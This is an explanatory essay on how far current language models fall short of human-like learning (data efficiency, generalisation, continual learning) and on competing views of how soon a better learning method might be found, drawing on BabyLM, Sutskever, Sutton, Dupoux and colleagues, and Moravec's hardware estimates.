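# Whether machine learning systems can learn the way people do, and how long it may take to discover such methods

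## What it means to learn the way people do, and how large the gap is

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn skills from data, rather than following rules written by a programmer as older programs did. Its most widely used products are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software and answer questions on law, medicine and most other subjects, and they learned to do this from more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. People learn from far less. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that many words, a teenager learns to drive in tens of hours, and a new employee learns most of a job by doing it.

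Researchers debating human-like learning use the term to mean the ability to learn a new domain from little data, apply that knowledge well beyond the examples, and retain it while learning more. Whether AI systems can acquire that ability, and how soon, depends partly on what they do now.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters (or weights). At the start these numbers are random. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the network in small units. Each unit is a token, on average about three quarters of an English word. At every position the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next, and the training program compares this with the token that does come next. The penalty for a passage,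 its loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss; if it gave one in a hundred, 4.6. The program then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. Nobody programs in any grammar or facts. The network picks them up because they help to predict text.

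After pretraining, a network is good at continuing a document but unreliable at most other things, so developers train it further. In one common method, people rate its answers, and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Another method, which has grown in importance, is reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal) on tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. As the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes it in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, a checker picks out the successful ones, and the model trains on those much as it trained on web text.

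Patel regards this as a way of manufacturing data, and it works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If a model solves a task once in a thousand tries, it has roughly a 40% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, but a model that never solves the task gains nothing from more attempts. According to Patel, this is why AI companies first pay experts in many fields, at least hundreds for each skill, to write out worked examples.

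Companies normally freeze a model's parameters when they release it, so a user who tells the chatbot it did well changes nothing inside it. The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains for general readers. A network stores what it has learned across all its parameters, so adjusting them to fit new material overwrites the old. Developers can avoid this by retraining on the old and new material together, but that is slow and expensive. There is also a practical reason to freeze the parameters, which is that anyone could teach a model to be racist if it learned from every conversation.

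A chatbot's apparent memory is usually a file of notes that the surrounding software gives the model along with the user's message. Models can also pick up a task within a session without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. This can be quick, and a current model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example. The skill is lost when the session ends unless someone has saved notes on it. Developers can also add a small set of trainable parameters to the model's frozen ones. This works for modest updates but, as Transformer points out, it cannot handle larger changes of skill.

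### Four meanings of "learning like a person"

The complaint that AI systems don't learn the way people do combines several complaints, and a system could fix one without fixing the others.

The commonest is about quantity. Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The phrase "a given level of skill" matters, because a fair comparison has to hold the skill fixed and then count the examples. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a homely illustration in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*: an image classifier might need a thousand photographs of bananas to recognise bananas with 91% accuracy, where a person needs a few, or one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is Bouchard's term for a system that thinks, plans and learns as competently as a human being.)

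Whether the same classifier can recognise a cartoon banana depends on generalisation, the ability to handle cases unlike the ones in the training data. Generalisation is easy to confuse with sample efficiency, since learning from a few examples always means going beyond them somehow. But a test of sample efficiency would use more photographs, while a test of generalisation would use drawings. Bouchard also warns against mistaking breadth for generalisation. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, can play 57 Atari video games but could not play a 58th without training on it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in an interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental.

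A third complaint is that AI systems lack continual learning, which is lasting learning that goes on while a system is in use, without the loss of what it learned before. People do this all their lives, if imperfectly. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. That is true of the models' parameters but too strong as a claim about their behaviour, because models do pick things up within a session. They start the next session, however, with only the notes saved from earlier ones.

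The same three researchers also argue that people, unlike current AI systems, choose what to learn from. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or just sit and imagine what it could do, and can switch among these without anyone arranging it. For a language model, engineers collect and filter the data, decide the order of the training stages and design the rewards. Dupoux and colleagues describe learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts.

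Choosing what to observe matters because one well-chosen observation can be worth hundreds of arbitrary ones. The essay *The Trap of the Three Buckets* makes the general point that acting on the world distinguishes between hypotheses that passive observation does not. Suppose a learner wants to know at which of 1,000 temperature settings a material melts. If it picks its own tests, it can halve the range each time and finish in ten. If the settings arrive at random, it has to wait until the two on either side of the melting point have both appeared, which takes about 1,500 draws on average. The ability to choose is therefore probably best thought of as one reason people need little data, more than as a separate goal. Some of the human advantage may also come from the freedom to choose observations, which is outside the learning method in the narrow sense.

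### Words heard and tokens trained on

Language is where the comparison of quantities is easiest to make, because one can count words on both sides.

In the BabyLM challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on roughly as much language as a child meets. The organisers started from an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). Over twelve years that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which they rounded up to a limit of 100 million. A smaller limit of 10 million words represents the first two to five years of life. Both limits still apply in the fourth edition (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

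Patel reaches a higher estimate by assuming that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, which gives about 210 million words by the age of 18. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens, counting each word as one token. At three quarters of a word per token, it would be about 280 million. The hourly rate seems high compared with the recordings behind the BabyLM figure, but those covered children under about four, who don't read.

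Patel estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Published figures are towards the bottom of that range, with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Developers of the strongest models rarely publish this figure, so the top of the range is a guess.

Dividing one by the other, with words converted to tokens, gives the following.

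| Person | Language met | Ratio if the model saw 20 trillion tokens | Ratio if it saw 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young child, smaller BabyLM budget | 10 million words (13 million tokens) | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| Child of 12 or 13, main BabyLM budget | 100 million words (133 million tokens) | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Adult of 18, Patel's hourly rate | 210 million words (280 million tokens) | 70,000 | 700,000 |

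Whether the ratio is a hundred thousand or a million therefore depends mostly on the guess about how much data the model was trained on. Moving from the low guess to the high one changes the ratio by a factor of ten, while the choice between the teenager and the adult changes it by a factor of two. Patel's statement that the difference is close to a million-fold reflects the upper end of Patel's range, and the lower end is 50,000.

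Some published estimates of the gap are smaller, mostly because they are older. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude (a thousand to ten thousand times), based on models from 2023 and earlier. A year later Hu and colleagues, in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), kept the child at 100 million words but raised the gap to five to six orders of magnitude because models were now trained on "trillions" of words. One trillion words doesn't quite support that estimate, since it is only ten thousand times 100 million. A gap of five orders requires 10 trillion words and a gap of six requires 100 trillion, which happens to match Patel's range for frontier models.

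A bigger problem with all these ratios is that they compare amounts of data without holding skill constant, while sample efficiency is the amount of data needed to learn *the same* skill. A frontier model finishes training with a working knowledge of many languages, programming and much of the scientific literature, which an 18-year-old lacks, but the 18-year-old can do things the model can't. A network needs vastly less than 20 trillion tokens to learn decent English grammar alone. The best entries in the first BabyLM challenge were limited to 100 million words of training text, yet on the competition's tests they beat Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on trillions.

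*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives good reasons to think the gap in language learning hasn't closed. BabyLM entrants may train their models on the same text repeatedly, in recent editions up to ten times, so a model with a budget of 100 million words can process a billion. A child hears each sentence once. The organisers reply that people revisit their memories of what they heard, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification offered for treating this as equivalent to repeated training. The text is also not much like what a child hears. In the first competition's collection, only 5% came from recorded speech to children, against 31% from film subtitles and 25% from Wikipedia and its simplified edition. One winner in the third competition used no child-directed speech.

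Even with these advantages, models trained on about as much language as a child hears generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. The usual test is also fairly easy, since the model only has to assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in one grammatical detail, whereas people can judge a single sentence on its own. Making the training text more like what children hear has had mixed effects on scores, which Bazin and colleagues take as a sign that models and children process language in importantly different ways.

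For grammar, then, people need less language than models do, but the ratio is much smaller than a hundred thousand. The headline ratios compare the amount of text used to give a frontier model its whole range of knowledge and skill with the amount of language a person takes in while becoming a competent adult, and nobody has a good way to compare those two outcomes. The ratios also leave out everything a child sees and touches. It seems safe to say that people need far less language than current models do, but the figures don't support a precise multiple for learning in general.

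### Two questions that the debate runs together

If the gap is large, we can ask whether closing it requires a learning method that nobody has yet discovered, and how long that discovery would take. Writers on AI often treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second, concluding that human-like AI is far off because current methods lack something basic.

Three positions dominate the argument. The first is that an undiscovered method is needed, because no method now in use learns the way the brain does. The second adds that such methods have tended to appear soon after computing (processing power and memory) became cheap enough for one researcher to experiment with them, so this one should too. The third is that known methods will close the gap, or that AI doesn't need human-like learning because a company only has to train a model once and can then run any number of copies.

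In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that AGI could come soon even if it needs an advance as large as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers, which took off around 2010). He estimates a 25% chance that such an advance will arrive within five years, using a rule of thumb based on how long ago the last one came. Readers can doubt that number and still accept that needing a major advance doesn't necessarily mean a long wait.

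Steven Byrnes and Bouchard agree that something fundamental is missing, but they give very different timelines. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain, expects that language models will never reach AGI and thinks a different method must exist, because the human brain runs one. In 2025 he guessed that this new kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", and suspected that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. Bouchard also believes that making current models bigger will not produce AGI, and that several problems in basic research stand in the way. The same year, Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Beyond that, Bouchard argues in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that nobody can tell whether it is 30 years away or 120.

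Samuel Knoche describes Byrnes and Bouchard as drawing opposite conclusions from a shared premise. He disagrees with both and thinks the missing ingredients will look fairly familiar. Byrnes has objected that the two views are compatible, and up to a point they are, since a method that nobody knows how to find could turn up in 2030 or in 2080. They do disagree about the next few years, and the number of words a child hears has no bearing on that disagreement. Byrnes refuses to rule out 2030 because deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012 and language models went from their beginnings to GPT-4 in five years. Bouchard thinks that progress in basic science is unpredictable and that near-term dates require several unsolved problems to be solved at once.

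## The view that an undiscovered learning method is needed

Several of the researchers who think AI needs a new way of learning helped to build the current one. They accept that today's systems are capable, but say that developers have added skills by adding data and computing, while the learning itself is still about as wasteful as before. Human learning shows that a better method exists. Researchers who hold this view disagree about what that method is, and some think they already have part of it.

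### What a game-playing network lacked

The modern form of the argument dates from a time when deep learning was breaking records in image and speech recognition. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasted two ways of learning. A system can find features of its input that predict the right answer, which the paper calls pattern recognition, or it can build a model of the objects that produced the input and what makes them behave as they do. Such a model can answer questions that nobody trained it on. Someone who understands why a tower of blocks stands up can guess what would happen if half the blocks were made of lead. A pattern recogniser might need new training for that, and a network of the time needed between 100,000 and 200,000 example scenes just to judge whether small towers would fall.

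Their main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. In 2015 DeepMind trained a network called DQN (deep Q-network) on it by reinforcement learning. After 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth as well as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Two of the researchers then tried the game themselves. After watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and playing for at most 20, both beat the professional's average score.

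Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to what people already know when they start the game. By about two months, babies expect objects to keep existing, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another. Lake and colleagues call this intuitive physics. It lets a new player see birds and ice floes, while DQN receives only pixels. People also have intuitive psychology, an early grasp of other people's goals, which helps them learn from watching an expert. If the expert steers clear of the birds, a viewer can infer that the birds are probably dangerous without first losing a life to them.

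People also look for causes, and they build new concepts out of old parts. A person who sees a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, break it into strokes and invent a plausible new character in the same style. Finally, people learn to learn, so each task they learn helps them pick up related ones faster.

One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human player had years of relevant experience and DQN started from nothing. The paper agrees and says this is its point: people never start from scratch, so the problem is how a machine could acquire rich knowledge and use it to learn quickly. The paper takes no position on whether the knowledge is innate.

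This makes Lake and colleagues' thesis weaker than the one it is sometimes used to support. They thought neural networks might well acquire these abilities, either by design or from experience with related tasks, but they doubted that training a network purely to predict would be enough. They pointed out that a person can switch to losing at Frostbite on purpose, or to beating a friend by only a few points, whereas DQN would have to be retrained. Today's language models, however, learn mostly by prediction and take on odd new goals from a sentence of instruction. The difference in the amount of practice has held up better as evidence, and most recent versions of the argument start from it.

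### Better data or better learning

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI systems have improved greatly in the last few years without learning much more from each example. Patel attributes the gains to broader and better data, and to using computing power to generate more of it.

Part of the evidence comes from job advertisements by companies that supply training data to AI developers. These companies recruit specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings and consultants to write template market research. Patel argues that these tasks are narrow, and that a system that learned as people do would not need hundreds of experts for each one, especially after pretraining had given it broad knowledge.

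Patel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models whose parameters anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can in effect copy a leading model's data by asking it questions through its public interface and training on the answers, but they can't see its training settings or the details of its design. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those secrets were what mattered.

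This second piece of evidence seems weaker than the first, because a short lag could mean that data drives progress or just that good methods don't stay secret for long. Methods also spread through published papers and people changing jobs. In May 2026 Google released a conversation among four leaders of Gemini, its family of AI models. Hindustan Times' *Google’s 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years* reported that by August three of them had left or announced that they were leaving: Noam Shazeer for OpenAI, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals to start a company.

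The conversation gives Patel some support. According to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Google's models were not much bigger than those of three or four years earlier, yet they could do far more. Each new version of the small model, Flash, had matched or beaten the previous version of the large one, Pro. The team achieves this largely through distillation, in which a small network learns from a large network's outputs. An ordinary training example gives only the right answer, but the large network supplies a probability for every possible answer, so the small one also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. The method has changed only modestly since the original paper, which some of the same people wrote roughly a decade ago.

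A small model can improve a lot without any new principle of learning if something better is available to teach it. But distillation also blurs Patel's distinction. The small network learns more from the same text once the large one has marked it up, and whether to call that better data or better learning is partly a matter of taste.

Later in the conversation, one of the four says that people learn a thousand times more efficiently than language models. The transcript attributes this to Shazeer, but its labels are unreliable (it attributes the same joke about having twins to two different people), and the speaker may have been Dean. The speaker adds that a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on "trillions and trillions". By those figures the ratio is at least a thousand, since a thousand billion words is one trillion.

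None of the four says that closing this gap needs an unknown principle. They talk of algorithmic improvements that would get more out of every token, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who stayed at Google, expects major innovations to come within the existing architecture. Dean's public position is a little stronger. In *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*, Sharon Goldman (2024) reported him as saying that AI needs "algorithmic breakthroughs". His new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning and other fields, according to Fortune (2026). Patel thinks the big laboratories have a similar plan for the jobs that are hard to train for. They would automate AI research first, then leave sample efficiency to the automated researchers.

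### A world too big to learn in advance

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a different complaint, which would apply even if data were unlimited. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continuously from their own experience. They explain their reasoning, which they call the "big world hypothesis", in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

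The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any system that has to act in it. A network of any size can hold only an approximation of the world, and the best approximation depends on where the system is and what it is doing. A courier who can remember only 100 streets in a city of 10,000, and has to choose them in advance, might reasonably memorise the busiest. A courier who keeps learning will do better by remembering the streets in this month's district and forgetting last month's. A larger training set would help the first courier choose better streets, but the choice would still be made in advance.

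For the same reason, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake". A simulator is also much smaller than the world, so a system trained in one learns the simulator's simplifications. Sutton thinks even the phrase "continual learning" is a symptom of the problem, because until recently nobody would have imagined learning that wasn't continual.

How much this matters depends on the job. In chess or formal mathematics, the rules fully define the task, a computer can check every result, and synthetic data works very well. The argument is strongest for work such as a job in a particular office, where the knowledge needed is specific to that office and keeps changing. Even there, a developer can retrain the model every few months, so the argument depends on whether the surroundings change faster than that. Sutton also thinks some of the ideas needed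 for the missing method are already known. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his group.

### Practice that doesn't carry over

Ilya Sutskever thinks the main problem is that training a model in one thing does little to help it with another. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever says that current models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

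He suspects that companies unintentionally make this worse. Teams that design reinforcement learning tasks base them on the public tests that will be used to compare their next model with its rivals. Because skills don't carry over well to other tasks, a model can get excellent test results and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

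Sutskever would like to see more use of value functions, which give a running estimate of how well things are going. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A teenager learning to drive has a similar sense from the first lesson, without anyone keeping score. But Sutskever thinks a value function would only save time, and that the same results could be reached more slowly without one.

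He thinks people have a better learning method, and not just a better inheritance, because they also learn mathematics and programming well, which their ancestors had no need for. He says he has views about the principle involved but can't discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. Outsiders can therefore evaluate only his track record, which is very good. He also says individual neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. That would weaken his case, because part of the human advantage would then come from a more powerful machine.

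### A learner that runs its own training

The most detailed proposal, from Dupoux and colleagues, is a three-part design for automating the work that engineers now do when they train a model.

System A learns by observation. It hides part of a stream of data and learns to predict that part from the rest, as a language model does with the next token. Babies seem to do something similar with speech. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse with those of other languages. This kind of learning copes well with huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next and has trouble telling a cause from a coincidence.

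System B learns by trying actions and repeating those that bring a reward, much as a child learns to walk. It can find solutions nobody has shown it, but it needs a great many attempts, and somebody has to define the reward.

System A and System B can each make up for weaknesses in the other. System A can turn raw pixels into a short description of the scene, which leaves System B far fewer possibilities to search. It can also provide a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, so that System B can simulate actions before taking them. When System A's predictions fail, the size of the error can serve as a reward for exploring. System B, in turn, points the eyes, or the robot's camera, at things that System A can't yet predict well.

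Researchers have already combined the two in game-playing programs such as MuZero, but engineers fixed in advance how the parts would interact. Dupoux and colleagues would have a controller, System M, manage those interactions instead. System M would use a few summary signals, such as how uncertain the system is or how fast it is improving, to open or close the connections between System A, System B and a store of memories. It would not process images or movements itself. One of their biological examples is sleep, when the brain cuts itself off from the senses and the muscles, replays its memories and goes on learning from them.

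Learning by imitation shows why such switching would be useful. A child first moves at random, which teaches System A what the child's movements do. Then the child watches somebody else, and System A learns how that person's actions unfold. The two bodies differ, so the child has to work out which of its own movements would have the same effect, and System B then practises them. If practice goes badly, the child goes back to watching. Robotics companies mostly avoid the problem of matching movements between different bodies by having people steer the robots directly, which gives clean data but limits how quickly the companies can add new skills.

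System M must come from somewhere, and the three researchers' answer is a simulated evolution. If $\phi$ stands for a system's "genes", the aim is to choose $\phi$ so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\; B_0{:}B_K)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the system did over its whole life, and $A_0{:}A_K$ and $B_0{:}B_K$ are the successive states of Systems A and B. The genes fix their starting states, $A_0$ and $B_0$, and also System M, which stays the same for life and governs how A and B change with experience. Engineers would have to design only the measure of success and the simulated environments.

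The difficulty is the amount of computation required. The outer search treats an entire life as one data point, and the paper describes millions of lives, each with millions of observations. A million lives with a million observations each would already make a trillion observations, and a child surely takes in more than a million. The simulated worlds would also have to be realistic and run faster than real time. The authors call their design a blueprint and expect the full version to take a long time.

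They also list existing research on nearly every part of it. Some systems already choose which examples to learn from, some adjust the difficulty of their own tasks, and some decide when to plan and when to react. Nobody has built a single controller that does all of this at once. Building one could be as hard as any discovery, but it's a different problem from finding a missing principle, so on this account "undiscovered" may be slightly the wrong word.

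### From "no system does this" to "a breakthrough is required"

Bouchard's version of the view is a list of unsolved research problems, with data efficiency and generalisation as separate items. Such a list is more discouraging if the problems are independent, and nobody knows whether they are. If there were five independent problems, each with an even chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of solving all five in that time would be about 3%. But if Sutskever is right that one principle underlies people's ability to learn quickly and to generalise, a single discovery could solve several of them at once.

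People learn from little data, so some method of doing it exists. No AI system does it, so nobody has built that method into a machine. All these arguments depend on the further step that the method is unknown, which doesn't follow. Researchers might have the parts but not have put them together, as Dupoux and colleagues roughly describe the situation, or they might never have tried very hard.

The main reply to this view is that AI developers have had little reason to limit the data they use, so their systems' heavy use of it is poor evidence of what known methods could do. This is clearest for game-playing programs. A program that plays against itself can easily produce new games, so its designers have no reason to care whether it needs a thousand of them or a hundred million. They make the network small and fast and let it play. Developers of language models had a similar advantage for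 years because they could copy text from the web.

Patel concedes much of this. Training a programmer who had to read every public code repository to become competent would not be worth the money, because a human career is short and a person can work on only one project at a time. An AI company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions, so the model can be profitable even if it learns from data very inefficiently.

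There is also some evidence that methods can learn from less data when people try to make them do so. Lake and colleagues reported results from improved versions of DQN that came out within about a year of the original. One of them, which was more selective about which past moments it replayed during training, reached 19% of the professional's Frostbite score after 116 hours of play. That is about twice the score the original reached after 924 hours, and the method was a refinement of a familiar one. The BabyLM entries that beat Llama 2 are a similar case, since the rules limited how much training data their designers could use.

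Both results leave most of the gap open. After two hours of play, the improved DQN was still barely better than a program pressing buttons at random.

Holders of the view answer that data is expensive in some fields, and that AI systems need just as much of it there. Patel's best example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours and then do useful work with it, so the hardware is evidently good enough for many jobs but lacks a system that can learn to control it. Such a system would have an enormous market, yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced a robot that can handle complex, open-ended tasks. Self-driving cars have also needed far more driving data than any teenager does, and AI developers spend billions of dollars a year on expert examples that a more efficient learner wouldn't need. Even web text is running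 short. Sutskever points out that the supply is finite, which gives every large developer a reason to get more out of each page.

This is a good answer, but it is better evidence that the problem is hard than that the solution is unknown. A company that needs a better model by next year can buy more data and be fairly sure of an improvement, whereas research on learning methods may produce nothing. Sutskever himself says that scaling appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to invest. He adds that it "sucked out all the air in the room", and that there are now more companies than ideas. If he is right, companies had a strong incentive to find methods that need less data, but mostly spent their money on buying more data instead.

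Investors have begun to fund the search for new learning methods. Flapping Airplanes, a new research company, raised $180 million in January 2026 to look for ways of training on far less data. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025. These are large sums for companies with no product, but Patel told Sutskever in their interview that OpenAI and similar companies were reported to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that those companies split their budgets among many projects and that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers.

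The lack of success so far is stronger evidence that a method is missing if many people have tried to produce human-like learning. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that known methods are good enough. If hardly anyone has tried, there might be a 90% chance of seeing no success so far even if known methods are good enough, so the failure should raise that person's belief in a missing method only from 50% to 53%. If many capable and well-funded groups have tried, that chance might be 30%, and the belief should rise to 77%. These percentages are made up, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact values. Robotics looks more like the second case, since good teams have long wanted robots that learn quickly. Language models look more like the first, because until recently their developers could get more text whenever they needed it.

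## The view that the method will follow once individual researchers can afford the computing

How seriously researchers have been able to try to build a human-like learner has depended partly on their computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI researchers had spent thirty years on machines with barely the power of an insect's nervous system, so their poor results were no reason to give up on their ideas. He expected AI to match people once a machine as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, reasoned similarly in 2009. Steven Byrnes goes further and thinks the computing is already cheap enough and only the idea is missing.

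If they are right, the search for a human-like learning method has only recently become affordable, and it may not take much longer.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a figure for the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do much the same job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

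$$100 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10^{9}\ \text{instructions per second},$$

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This estimate is for a program that does the brain's work efficiently. It comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

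The doubtful step is the last one, scaling up by volume. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would have given a million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. Volume may be the better guide, since much of the brain's bulk consists of connections, but measurements of the retina can't show whether it is.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate way to measure that fraction, so the agreement is only weak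 evidence for his estimate. Chess has also turned out to need far less computing than Deep Blue used. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play better than any person.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

A powerful enough computer is useless without a program to run on it. Moravec's reason for expecting the program to follow is historical.

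Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). In the 1950s the few AI laboratories had the largest computers of the day. Then their funding shrank while the number of research groups grew, so the groups used each improvement to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A laboratory in the 1960s paid millions of dollars for a computer that ran at close to 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s a Vax computer with the same speed cost $100,000, a few years later a Sun workstation cost $10,000, and by 1990 a basic personal computer cost $1,000.

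After that there was little point in buying anything cheaper, and researchers finally got faster machines. The power available to one program doubled every year, to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Moravec's later note *AI's Sudden Boil* gives the figure for 2000 as 1,000. Old ideas began to work. Programs learned to read print and transcribe speech, and robot vehicles drove across country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

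Faster computers also changed which methods were worth using. Moravec explains that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were small and carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare an image with so many hypotheses that it had too many settings for a programmer to adjust, and a learning procedure adjusted them better. Programs for reading print also came to rely more on learning. In the late 1980s, on 10-MIPS machines, programmers still designed the detectors for parts of letters, but once machines passed 100 MIPS, the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

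His history therefore connects cheap computing with learning in particular, but not with learning from little data. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. If more computing mainly helps methods that use more data, it could keep producing the kind of system that critics of today's AI complain about.

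Another difficulty is that AI laboratories in those decades were short of money as well as fast computers, and either shortage could have slowed their progress. Because winning at chess was good publicity, computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines from 1960 onwards, and chess programs kept improving while the rest of AI stalled. This makes a shortage of computing a more convincing explanation for the stall. But the improvement came largely from examining about ten million times as many sequences of moves, which programmers already knew how to do. Nobody knows how to write the learning method at issue here.

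### Why the cheap machine counts

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure. He expected their successors to pass it within ten years, but he did not expect AI to come from them. They cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists needed them for simulations that nothing else could run, and nobody would use one to imitate a single person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". A machine that did a person's job would make economic sense only when it cost less than the person, and he suggested $1,000 for its "brain".

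Events have contradicted Moravec's view. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers, and the most capable systems have come from the largest computers. Moravec foresaw part of the reason, since he expected factories to train robots on big computers and copy the results into many small ones. But he didn't conclude that anyone would pay for a very large machine to do the training.

A better argument for this view is that cheap computing makes failed experiments affordable. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recalls reading Moravec in the mid-2000s and dismissing the idea as "magical thinking". He believed algorithms came from deep mathematical insight, which buying a large computer wouldn't supply. He changed his mind as deep learning kept succeeding and as he came to think that papers misrepresent how discoveries happen. Papers usually present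 a new method as the product of reasoning, but he thinks trial and error and luck play an enormous part.

A small change in a network's design or settings can determine whether it works at all. Suppose one in a hundred versions of a good idea works. A researcher who can afford three attempts has a 3% chance of finding a working version and will probably conclude that the idea is bad. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Once one version works, the researcher can find out why, remove the parts that don't matter and make the rest reliable. Branwen says the old research literature is full of correct ideas that their inventors couldn't afford to test at a useful size.

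Legg (2009) had made the case more briefly in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his yearly review of his own predictions. He argued that more computing gives researchers a better tool for finding the right algorithm, and also lets the algorithm be less efficient, so more algorithms are acceptable.

Legg had described how he expected this to happen in a London talk that October, summarised in David Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009). By the early 2020s, desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second), and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then work on brain-like designs. Those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster, and an almost human-level system might suddenly become far more capable. In this sequence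 researchers use desktop computers to find the method and a supercomputer to scale it up, so it does not depend on Moravec's assumption that the large machines would not be used for AI.

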